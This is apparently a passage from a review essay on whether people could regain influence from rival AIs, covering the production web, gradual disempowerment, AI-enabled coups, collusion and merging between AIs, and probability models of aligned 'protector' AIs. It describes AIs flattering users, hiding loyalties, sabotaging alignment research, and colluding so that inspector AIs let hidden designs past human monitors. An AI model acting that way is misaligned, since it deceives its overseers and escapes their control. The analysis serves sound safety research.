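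Some of the technology Duettmann recommends could help people keep a way back. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each program access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part does not automatically control the rest. Another is an encrypted AI model that can make only encrypted predictions, which are useless until a person unlocks them with a secret key. She says this is not yet practical for large systems.

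Most of her case is about avoiding a takeover, using protections that people would have to put in place beforehand. She also claims that unipolar government has historically accompanied totalitarianism and that divided institutions have proved more resilient, but she does not examine particular cases. The worlds she prefers also still have working human institutions. Her arguments give less support to the idea that people could regain influence from a group of AIs that had already taken it.

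### Survival without influence

A more general argument for optimism comes from biology. Powerful creatures with conflicting interests seldom exterminate one another. Some cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because both benefit, with the wolves keeping other predators away and finding rodents more easily among the monkeys. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, and most species ignore one another. On this view, greater intelligence would make it easier for AIs to destroy people but also easier to work with them or avoid them, so there is no special reason to expect destruction.

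Counting peaceful relationships between species makes the risk look smaller than it is, because in most of those pairs neither species has much that the other wants. People have wiped out many rainforest plants and animals out of indifference, by clearing the land they lived on. AIs that wanted the Earth's surface for power plants and factories might do the same to people without any hostility. The argument also gives no reason to think that the two effects of intelligence would cancel out.

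Even if this argument is right, it is only about survival. Bees benefit from human farming but have no say in it. Hanson's retirees would have a "comfortable if not central place" from which to watch the robots' world. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi agrees with a similar picture, in which AIs do essentially all the work and people live on income from land or companies they own. These people might be rich and safe, but they would not have recovered in the stricter sense, because they would have no real share in large decisions.

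Owning property can sometimes give people a say in decisions. A landowner can refuse to sell a site, and shareholders can replace a company's directors. But these powers exist only if someone will enforce them against the AIs. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreigners in the United States can enforce contracts although they cannot vote in many elections. They use this to show that AIs could have secure property without political rights, but people living under AIs could also end up with property and no political rights.

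Trade would do more to restore people's influence if they controlled something that several AIs wanted and none could easily seize. They could then ask for political rights in exchange, and trade with another AI if one refused. Exposure could help if it brought down one ruler while another was willing to give people a role in what replaced it. Otherwise, people might live comfortably among rival AIs for centuries and still have nothing to offer the next time the AIs came into conflict.

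## Rival AIs that serve people and rival AIs that do not

People's options for regaining lost influence depend on whom the rival AIs serve. Suppose five AIs run the world. If each obeys a government or the owners of a company, a few thousand people still hold all five poles, and everyone else has to regain a share from them. Those few thousand may be selfish or cruel, but any of them could order an AI to give something back, and it would obey. If the five AIs are misaligned, they would not obey such an order from anyone. People would have to win over one of the AIs or somehow gain a pole of their own.

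A single measure of humanity's influence can hide this difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that the scale does not specify how people share that influence or which decisions they can still contest. A world ruled by five families might score well even if everyone else had permanently lost their influence.

Rival AIs that serve people could also stop serving them. Some of the best-known arguments about multipolar worlds claim that competition would slowly weaken people's control over such AIs.

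### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, several technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms without it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms make deals faster than people can, and they increasingly trade with one another. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. One firm in the web then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the web's human workers have retired on generous terms.

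People have little reason to object at first, because the web sells them goods very cheaply. Its firms switch from banks to faster digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Lawyers struggle to bring a case, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot get past its defences. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people die out.

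Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In this version, governments could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

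The ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it does not matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone who wanders off will catch up, and different people may take the lead, but the group still gets there.

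If Critch is right, having many poles removes one way to recover. A singleton could reverse course by changing its own policy, but no single firm in the production web could reverse the web's course, and closing one firm would only pass its business to the others. People would have to weaken the competition between firms, which would require many firms and countries to act together. This would be easiest early on, but goods would be cheap then and few people would see a problem.

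### Would aligned firms still serve their owners?

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, asked in the discussion of the post why any of this would happen if the firms' AIs were aligned with their shareholders. An aligned firm would automate its work, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently, but it would spend the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other firms worked to secure electricity. The AI running it would also have good reason to tell the board what was happening.

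Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition gradually weakens it. In his scenario, the AI in charge of a company at first meets the board regularly so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law may hinder one.

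Christiano would still call such an AI misaligned. To him, an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. He and Critch therefore disagree partly about what "misaligned" means. They also disagree about how much looking after people would set a firm back. Christiano thinks it takes so few resources that a firm could do it and barely fall behind its competitors, while Critch expects the small advantages of neglecting people to add up.

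Critch also suggests that the parts of rival countries devoted to production would cooperate better than the countries themselves could, because those parts have simpler goals. Christiano answered that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Firms that compete for profit have to bargain over the gains from cooperation like anyone else, so this part of Critch's account needs more support than he gives it.

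Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that only a few parties would need to agree. The world economy was then more than $130 trillion, of which the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for more than $40 trillion and China for more than $14 trillion. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less than the threat of extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would learn that they and everyone else were about to die. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over.

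Recovery depends mostly on whether an AI gives back what it controls when its owners ask. If it does, the owners can reverse their loss, although they may fall behind their competitors. Each of Critch's boards might be reluctant to ask first, but an agreement between them could still work years later. If the AIs would refuse, such an agreement would come too late.

### Economy, culture and state

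In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from companies to all of society. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well mainly because they could not function without people. AI could end that dependence even if no AI tried to seize power.

The economy currently depends on people as workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. If AIs did the work, most people would lose their wages, and strikes and boycotts would lose their force. People might still grow richer in absolute terms while almost all economic activity came to serve purposes other than theirs. In a worse case, AIs would bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

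Ideas have also needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Once AIs can create and pass on ideas among themselves, an ideology could keep spreading after its human followers are gone.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Some states that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, depend less on their citizens and are less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to behave similarly. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders or let a government fall, but a government with automated forces would not face that danger. It might also be able to stop protests before they began.

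Using one of these systems to fix a failure in another can make matters worse. If people lose their wages, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But then the state would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and citizens would depend on the state for food. If AI-made culture became harmful, the state could regulate it, but officials would then have more power over what voters read and believe. Giving voters more power over the state would leave the state more exposed to a harmful culture. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.

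Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". Past oppressive systems still relied on people, so people kept some influence over them, and the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. An economy or state that did not rely on people could keep working well by its own measures for as long as its machines did, however badly people fared.

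The case rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. The closest thing to direct evidence is rentier states, and even they employ human soldiers and officials. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests an earlier, more easily observed stage in which people compete against teams of people and AIs before they compete against AIs alone. If those teams win business but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people still do some of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If failing institutions also delayed new chip plants and power stations, people might have more time to recover than these scenarios allow.

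### Would people keep their share?

The main published reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson. He accepts that people would stop earning wages but argues that some would still own companies, land and shares. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to these owners, and their AIs could invest it for them. Even if AIs were paid, governments could tax their income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. People with money would then continue to shape culture through what they chose to buy.

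Davidson also asks how competition could disempower the heads of the leading governments and AI companies. There are only a few dozen of them, and if their AIs were aligned, they could ask for an honest warning and for help reaching an agreement. He therefore expects competition between aligned AIs to leave only a few people with power. He guesses that all people losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

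Davidson's economic reply is hard to reconcile with the proposals by Assadi and by Salib and Goldstein to let AIs own property. If AIs could own capital, income from it would no longer go only to people. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author expects AI rights to be where people's safeguards first start to break down.

Another author questioned whether people who held formal power would keep real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends them. Similarly, a large institution's AIs might serve the institution more faithfully than they serve the person nominally in charge. A critic replied that British kings lost their power through force and the threat of it. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way knowing what could happen to them. If AIs had to use similar means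 to disempower rulers, the process would look much more like an ordinary takeover.

Davidson's reply is strongest when there are few poles. When he tries to write the most convincing story in which everyone is disempowered, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AIs for customers. The AIs do not seek power, but they pursue some worthless aims of their own. People who give them more freedom get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as a lack of concern for anything 20 years away. They choose AIs that flatter them and play down the danger. A shrinking minority still asks for honest advice. More poles make this story more plausible because no small group can meet and call a halt.

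But he doubts that AIs would remain slightly misaligned for long. People would put millions of them to work on alignment, and AIs good enough to help would make their successors better still. Slow change would also give people time to study the problem and respond. This is the clearest account of how a world of misaligned AIs could return to human direction. It requires that the AIs do not sabotage the research, and that the people who could correct them still want to.

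### Copying a rival's strategy

Davidson's suggestion that AIs could invest people's money for them is an instance of what Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. The name comes from a proof that the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins in certain board games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had such a strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

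Christiano assumes that for any plan that would bring a misaligned AI lasting influence, people with aligned AIs and similar resources could follow a matching plan and gain about as much. They would not need to know yet what they wanted, since they could seek flexible influence and decide later how to use it. If people start with 99 per cent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI with 1 per cent, people should end up with roughly 99 per cent of the influence.

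The assumption can fail in several ways:

- Alignment may be impossible, or it may make AIs so much slower or more expensive that people who use aligned AIs cannot keep up.
- People may spend their resources on other things. In one of Christiano's examples, a misaligned AI with 1 per cent of the world devotes everything to future influence, while people devote only a tenth of what they have. The AI then ends up with nearly 10 per cent of the influence.
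- People may reject good advice, or fail to understand a complicated plan well enough to approve it. A participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that if only 1 per cent of people listened properly to their AIs, human control over the future might fall to a hundredth of what it could have been.
- An AI that always follows its user's immediate wishes may be unable to carry out a plan that takes decades.
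- People need food, water and air, and a rival may be able to threaten these more cheaply than people can protect them. Davidson suggests that people could shelter in bunkers during the worst of the competition and later take back what their AIs had gained, which requires very loyal AIs.
- AIs that share exactly the same goals may cooperate more closely than people who disagree.

Christiano treats people's spending on other things as a one-time loss, because those who remain careful can still copy their rivals. But this assumption is about keeping a share of influence, so it offers little to people who have already lost theirs. Where people direct the AIs, copying would also help the AIs' owners keep their lead over everyone else. If the assumption is true, people are less likely to lose influence to misaligned AIs, but a concentration of power among people may be harder to reverse.

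### Small groups with obedient AIs

A few people could also seize power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine in *AI-enabled coups* how a small group, or even one person, might do this with AIs that surpass human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to do it.

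Even dictators rely on other people today, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, but leaders could replace those people with AIs loyal only to them. Someone could also build AIs with hidden loyalties, which later users would unknowingly inherit. A few officials might also keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to plan a coup while everyone else had only weaker ones.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies check their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the best models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. With several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI would not give anyone control of the whole army or civil service. Rivalry between countries is no substitute for this division within each country. Five rival countries could each suffer a coup, which would leave a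 multipolar world in which five small groups ruled everyone else.

Most people in that world would have lost their influence even though every AI was obedient. Their rulers would still be human and so might feel guilty, quarrel over the succession or want their subjects' approval. Foreign rivals might help a ruler's opponents, as states do now, but probably only for as long as it served their own interests.

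Coups could also hand power to misaligned AIs. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AIs to seize a country would have to trust them, and could not easily use other people to keep them under control. If the AIs gave power to the plotters as instructed, this would be some evidence that alignment was working. If the AIs kept it, the plotters would have removed the people who might have stopped them. In a multipolar world, misaligned AIs could take over this way one country at a time, and foreigners might not notice if the old leader still gave speeches and signed treaties.

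*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without rivals, an AI whose goal was human welfare could find it rational to leave people with a formal right to overrule it that no longer had any effect. Moving from many AIs to one would therefore not guarantee people real authority, even if the remaining AI meant well.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad for people than a takeover by humans. He argues that developers train AIs to be kind and honest, while people who would seize the world are likely to be unusually selfish, and some may be vengeful or sadistic. He admits that an AI that seized power would have escaped its training in at least one important respect, and that future AIs may learn mostly from tasks that reward success and have little to do with kindness. He also thinks a human dictator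 might behave better once secure, with less to gain from mistreating others. These arguments are about how well rulers would treat people and do not address whether they would give power back.

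## Game theory: bargains between AIs that leave people out

A small party in a parliament can choose the government when neither large party has a majority without it. People who had lost most of their influence to rival AIs might hope for a similar position. A simple voting game shows when they would have it.

Suppose that power comes in 100 units and that any group with at least 51 gets its way. People hold 2 units, and equally strong AIs share the other 98. Game theorists often measure a party's leverage by its Shapley value. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the share of all possible joining orders in which its arrival lifts the coalition from below 51 units to 51 or more.

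With two AIs, each holds 49 units. No party can win alone, but any two can, so the second to join always decides the result. People are second in a third of the orders, so their value is 1/3, the same as each AI's, though each AI has more than 24 times their power. With three AIs, each holds almost 33 units. Two AIs can win without people, and one AI cannot win even with people, so people never decide the result and their value is 0. With four AIs, each holds 24.5 units, and people decide the result only when they join third. They are third in a fifth of the orders, so their value is 1/5.

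Adding poles therefore does not steadily increase people's leverage. Their value falls back to 0 with five AIs and rises to 1/7 with six. With 98 AIs of one unit each, it is 2/99, close to people's 2% share of the units. If a single AI holds 60 units, people's value is 0 however the others divide the rest.

Even the best case is fragile. If one of the two equal AIs gains a single unit from the other, people's value drops from 1/3 to 1/6, and if it gains a second unit, it can win alone. If people lose one of their units and the AIs split it, neither AI can win even with people's help. The calculation also treats every order of joining as equally likely, whereas two AIs that understood each other well might always approach each other first. Real conflicts also have no exact threshold for winning. An army with 51 per cent of the power can easily lose, so people's 2 units might be worth very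 little to either AI.

People would also have trouble collecting their reward. Once an AI had used their 2 units to defeat its rival, it would hold nearly all the power and would no longer need them. They would have to collect the reward in advance or get a promise that the winner could not break.

### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AIs to make binding agreements with each other that people cannot join, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Point 34 imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. Yudkowsky thinks the obvious stable outcome is that the 20 cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

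Point 35 is about using AIs to check one another. Suppose one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while a second AI inspects the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that let its design through, and an inspector able to verify the commitment would accept. The designer could also hide in the design a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them, in a form that the inspector would recognise but people would not. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as one.

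The argument assumes that AIs can verify each other's commitments, that people cannot, and that people would add little to the deal. It also assumes that the AIs have something to gain from each other. They can gain even if they compete for the same resources, as when one wants to turn the universe into staples and the other into paperclips. If people might otherwise shut both AIs down, each would prefer half the universe, or even a coin toss for all of it, to nothing. Yudkowsky has said that only AIs with exactly opposite goals, or something equally exotic, would lack such gains.

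### Reading each other's code

Game theory has a precise version of the first assumption. Suppose two AIs play Salib and Goldstein's game, in which each player either attacks or holds back. Ordinarily, both would attack and get 1,000 points each, even though each would get 3,000 if both held back.

Now suppose each AI hands its decision to a program that can read the other's program before acting. One AI submits a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If the other AI submits the same program, each gets 3,000 points. An AI that switched to any other program would provoke an attack and get at most 1,000. Since neither can gain by switching alone, game theorists call the pair a program equilibrium. It holds without a court to enforce it, even if the two AIs never meet again.

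That rule is brittle, since one stray space in the code would start a war. More flexible programs hold back if they can prove that the other program will too, or if they simulate it and find that it does. But reading each other's code does not guarantee peace. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, and other pairs could support very unequal deals.

People could not easily join these bargains, because nobody can read a person's future decisions from their brain. They could appoint a machine to act for them, but they would have to understand what it would do, and the AIs would have to be sure that people could not override it.

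It is far from certain that AIs could read each other either. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) compares the idea to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. Today's AIs are huge arrays of numbers adjusted by training, and their goals are not written down in a form that a rival could inspect. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post that takes a position between Yudkowsky and his critics, adds that an AI might lie about which code it is running. The post expects AIs of roughly human ability to be bad at this kind of cooperation and to learn it only after a delay that is hard to predict.

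*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives two arguments that do not depend on reading code. One is that better reasoners reason more alike. If all superintelligences made decisions in much the same way, each could predict the others from its own reasoning, and they could conspire without communicating. This is the more speculative of the two arguments. AIs with different goals and strengths could reach different decisions by the same method, just as two excellent chess players may agree about which side is winning but still play for opposite sides.

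The other argument is that AIs would talk to each other more than to people. Rival AIs could hold thousands of meetings among themselves between two meetings with people. The others would learn of any offer people made to one AI, and could then make that AI a better one. Rival colonial powers could treat native peoples this way even while the powers hated each other. The argument requires only fast communication and some common understanding, and AIs are likely to have both before they can prove anything about each other's minds. Its conclusion is also weaker, because people would usually get a bad deal but might sometimes have something that one AI wanted enough to offer good terms for.

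### Merging

AIs could go further than a treaty and merge into one agent. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares them with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and work with incomplete information about each other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai suggests that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a third AI that serves both their goals.

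Suppose two equally strong AIs both want the Earth and the asteroids. The first values the Earth at 30 points and the asteroids at 70, and the second values them the reverse. A war would destroy a fifth of everything, so with an even chance of winning, each expects 40 points from fighting. Instead, they build a successor that maximizes their combined points. It uses the asteroids for the first AI's goals and the Earth for the second's, so each gets 70.

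The successor can give the two AIs' points different weights, but not simply in proportion to their strength. If the first AI had a 75 per cent chance of winning a war, it would expect 60 points from fighting and the second would expect 20. A successor that counted the first AI's points three times would use everything for that AI, because three times its gain of 30 points is more than the second AI's loss of 70. The second AI would rather fight than accept this, but equal weights would still suit both.

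Suppose that people need a tenth of the Earth to live on, and that leaving it to them would lose the second AI 7 points. The AIs would do better to leave people out of the bargain if people could do only 2 points' worth of damage before the AIs overcame them, but to include them if they could do 10 points' worth. A singleton with the same goals would make the same calculation, so once the AIs have merged, people gain nothing from there having been two.

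The AIs might be able to merge without reading each other's minds. They could agree on a design, build the successor at a site they both monitored, and transfer their resources to it in small steps. Each would still have to check that the design contained no hidden bias towards the other. People could also send monitors, but those monitors would not understand what they saw. The result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, like the joint AI in one ending of *AI 2027*, and the arguments that a singleton would be permanent would then apply to it.

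Dai later concluded in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs that could merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. This undermines Hanson's hope that the same law could protect people. Dai also concluded that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could probably not merge with one that doesn't, because the latter would be giving half the control over its future to a partner whose owners might change their minds. If merging is a large advantage, being under human direction would put an AI at a disadvantage.

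### Why the AIs might fight instead

States also have good reasons to avoid war, but they still fight. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is a failure of bargaining. Because war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, he argued, there is always some division that both would have preferred to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses this theory to ask when AIs and people would fail to agree on such a division. Much of his answer also applies to AIs bargaining with one another.

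One reason bargains fail is that the two sides disagree about who would win a war. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, a deal was possible because both sides agreed that their chances were even. If each thought it had a 70 per cent chance, each would expect to get 56 per cent of the original resources by fighting, and no division could satisfy both. Each side also knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate that strength. Goldstein adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that there have been no wars between AIs and people to learn from. Wars between AIs would be just as new, although AIs might judge each other's strength better than people can.

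A second cause is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal once it grows stronger. Suppose two AIs would have equal chances of winning a war today, but one would have a 90 per cent chance next year. This year's resources are worth 100 points and those of all later years 1,000, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources still to be won. If the declining AI fights now, it expects 440 points. If it waits, it can get at most 380 points, with all 100 this year and 280 later, because its rival could expect 720 by fighting next year and would accept no less. The declining AI therefore attacks now, although both AIs would have preferred a lasting deal worth 550 points each.

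Goldstein expects sudden jumps in AI ability to make this problem unusually severe. Some bargains themselves also change the balance of power. He cites the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage, so neither side could safely give it up. Two AIs dividing the world's chip plants would be in much the same position.

If AIs could verify each other's commitments, they could solve the second problem. The rising AI could rewrite itself so that it would keep the deal, or the two could merge before the balance shifted. Verification would also help with the first problem by letting an AI prove how strong it was, unless the proof revealed secrets that made the AI easier to attack.

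But commitments can cause wars as well as prevent them. Suppose each AI could expect to get 40 of 100 units by fighting. An AI that visibly bound itself to fight unless it received 59 would leave its rival to choose between accepting 41 units and fighting for an expected 40. Each AI would want to make such a threat before its rival did, perhaps before it had learned much about the rival. If both did so, their demands would add up to 118 units and they would have to fight. These threats are more effective when the AIs can read each other's code, since a threat works only if the other side can see that it is real. An AI could protect itself by committing never to give in to extortion, but two AIs with different ideas of a fair split might each regard the other's offer as extortion.

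So Yudkowsky's equilibrium is less certain than he suggests, at least while AIs are changing quickly and cannot yet inspect one another. But this uncertainty would not bring people into the agreement. A war between AIs might let people bargain by offering their support, or it might destroy their cities. Goldstein points out that nobody uses bargaining theory to explain why people step on anthills, and he limits his model to AIs with roughly human-level power because a much stronger side loses very little by fighting.

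### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could prevent AIs from colluding. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler 2025) restates the case. Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and watch what the others do. It is also easier when it doesn't require every AI to take part. People could therefore use many AIs with different training and opposing tasks, let them communicate only through narrow channels, and give each one a single question at a time with no memory of earlier ones. Some would propose answers and others would look for faults, so a single honest critic could expose a deception.

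Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can prevent them from doing so. Drexler objected that ruling out a whole approach takes something like a theorem, and that he had claimed only that some arrangements would work. Yudkowsky agreed that no proof was available and that weaker AIs might well fail to cooperate, but he asked how people would use those weaker AIs to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that people would first have the weaker AIs design and build strong defences, so that later AIs could plan whatever they liked with little effect.

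Yudkowsky also thought it was dangerous to build AIs that spy on each other, because they would have to become good at thinking about minds and deception. He preferred an AI that knew only about engineering, with an alarm that would go off if it began to think about minds at all.

*Cooperation with and between AGI's* gives Drexler's methods a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. It expresses doubt that ordinary software developers would pay the extra costs unless many people were worried about collusion.

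Once people have lost control, they no longer decide what each AI knows or whom it can talk to. A dozen AIs that ran the world would be few in number, deal with each other constantly and communicate freely, which are the conditions that Drexler says favour collusion. A single honest AI would also matter less, because it can ruin a deception by telling people the truth but cannot ruin an alliance that holds 51 units of power without it.

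Some of Drexler's advice might still have an effect after a takeover, because AIs with very different designs might continue to find each other hard to understand. Goldstein recommends variety for the same reason, and cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. Poor coordination among AIs would help people only if people still had some way to threaten them.

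### What would get people into the deal

The ability to verify each other's commitments mainly determines whether AIs reach a lasting agreement. Without it, people may find opportunities in the divisions between AIs, but they could lose those opportunities whenever the balance of power changed. The AIs could exclude people either way. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* observes that a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees.

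People's inability to verify AIs seems to matter less than Yudkowsky suggests. People often deal with parties whose minds they cannot read, by taking payment first or trading in small steps. In his exchange with Drexler, he argued that if people understood AIs well enough to join their agreements, they could bargain with a single AI and would not need several. This is only partly right, because a single AI that already held all the power would have no use for people's 2 units, however well they understood it, while one of two evenly matched AIs might bargain for them.

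The argument depends mostly on the assumption that people add little. In the merger example, people got their tenth of the Earth only if the AIs would have lost more than 7 points by excluding them. That loss could be very small compared with what the AIs stood to gain from space, so even a modest ability to help or do damage might get people somewhere to live. The AIs would give up much more by granting people a real share in large decisions, because people might use it to stop things the AIs wanted. What people could keep or regain control of therefore matters more than how many AIs there are, although rivalry can lead one of the AIs to offer people more for it.

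People could also be included if a powerful member of the agreement wanted them there. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* expects AIs that partly share human values to form a coalition, and expects the others to ally against it only out of necessity. A human-directed AI could also negotiate for people and understand the terms on their behalf. But if Dai is right, the other AIs would refuse to merge with it while people could still give it new orders. People would have to fix their wishes in advance and give up any further say in what the merged successor did, though it would take those wishes into account forever.

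## Probability: whether more AI value systems means more protectors

People would be more likely to be included in the AIs' bargains if at least one powerful AI wanted them included. The chance that such a protector exists seems to rise with the number of AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support this idea with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, it has a 10 per cent chance of being on people's side. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about 10 per cent of them will be advocates for people, because the share in a large sample tends to be close to the underlying chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is more likely to survive with these advocates than if its survival depends on one AI's values.

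The 10 per cent is only an illustration. They also say that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned, but they don't say how large it would have to be. Adding AIs can make people safer or less safe, depending on the size of that critical mass.

### How many protectors people need

Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being a protector, and that one protector is enough. The chance that none of them is a protector is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so people have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one.

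Now suppose that protectors can keep people safe only if they make up at least 20 per cent of the AIs. With one AI, people still have a 10 per cent chance of having enough protectors. With ten AIs, they need at least two protectors and have a 26 per cent chance of getting them. With fifty AIs, they need at least ten, but the average number is five, so their chance is about 2 per cent.

| What people need | 1 AI | 10 AIs | 50 AIs |
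|---|---|---|---|
| At least one protector | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| Protectors in at least 5% of the population | 10% | 65% | 89% |
| Protectors in at least 20% of the population | 10% | 26% | 2% |
| Any of these, if all the AIs succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

As the number of AIs grows, the share of protectors settles near 10 per cent. If people need a smaller share than that, they will almost certainly have enough protectors once there are enough AIs. If they need a larger share, they will almost certainly have too few protectors when there are many AIs, and their best hope is a small number of AIs, where luck can push the share well above 10 per cent. In this thought experiment, having many AIs therefore helps only if the required share is below the chance that each AI is aligned.

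Counting AIs is also misleading if some are much stronger than others. If one of the ten has more power than the other nine combined, it may be the only one whose values matter, in which case people's chance of being protected is back to 10 per cent.

### When AIs succeed or fail together

Real AIs' chances might not be independent. Training an advanced AI may cost far more than running it, so many organisations would probably buy or copy an existing system instead of building one. Those that built their own might copy a method that had already worked, to avoid the cost of a failed attempt. AIs might also help to design their successors and pass on their own flaws. If a flaw in a shared method made one AI misaligned, it would probably make the others misaligned too. If a thousand AIs all succeed or fail for the same reason, people have the same 10 per cent chance of a protector as they would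 with one AI.

However, companies adapt the same underlying model to different jobs by training it further on different data. This might give the AIs different goals, or it might only teach them which task to perform. Experiments can measure how similar today's models' answers and mistakes are, but two AIs could make different mistakes and still both be indifferent to people.

Partial dependence is more likely than either extreme. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the common method is sound. If it is, each AI has a 91 per cent chance of being a protector, and if it isn't, each has a 1 per cent chance. Each AI's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten AIs is a protector falls from 65 per cent under independence to about 19 per cent.

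Dependence between AIs helps people if they need a large share of the AIs to be protectors. With fifty independent AIs, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least 20 per cent of them will be protectors. If all fifty succeed or fail together, that chance is 10 per cent, because success would make every one of them a protector.

Making AIs more varied would make their chances of being aligned more independent, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that varied AIs might be harder to align with the same method. Variety could still be worthwhile. If one protector is enough, ten independent AIs are more likely to provide protection than a single AI with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, as long as each of the ten has more than about a 1 per cent chance. If people need two protectors, each AI's chance has to be above about 5.5 per cent.

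### Holding off hostile AIs

An AI can share humanity's values and still be too weak to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect cyberattackers to have the advantage when both sides have invested little, although this may change as investment grows. Suppose a protector's software has ten flaws, and an attacker finds one at random while the protector repairs one. The attack fails only if they chose the same flaw, which happens one time in ten. If the attacker finds nine and the protector repairs nine, the attack still succeeds nine times in ten, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the protector missed. If the protector repairs all ten, the attack cannot succeed.

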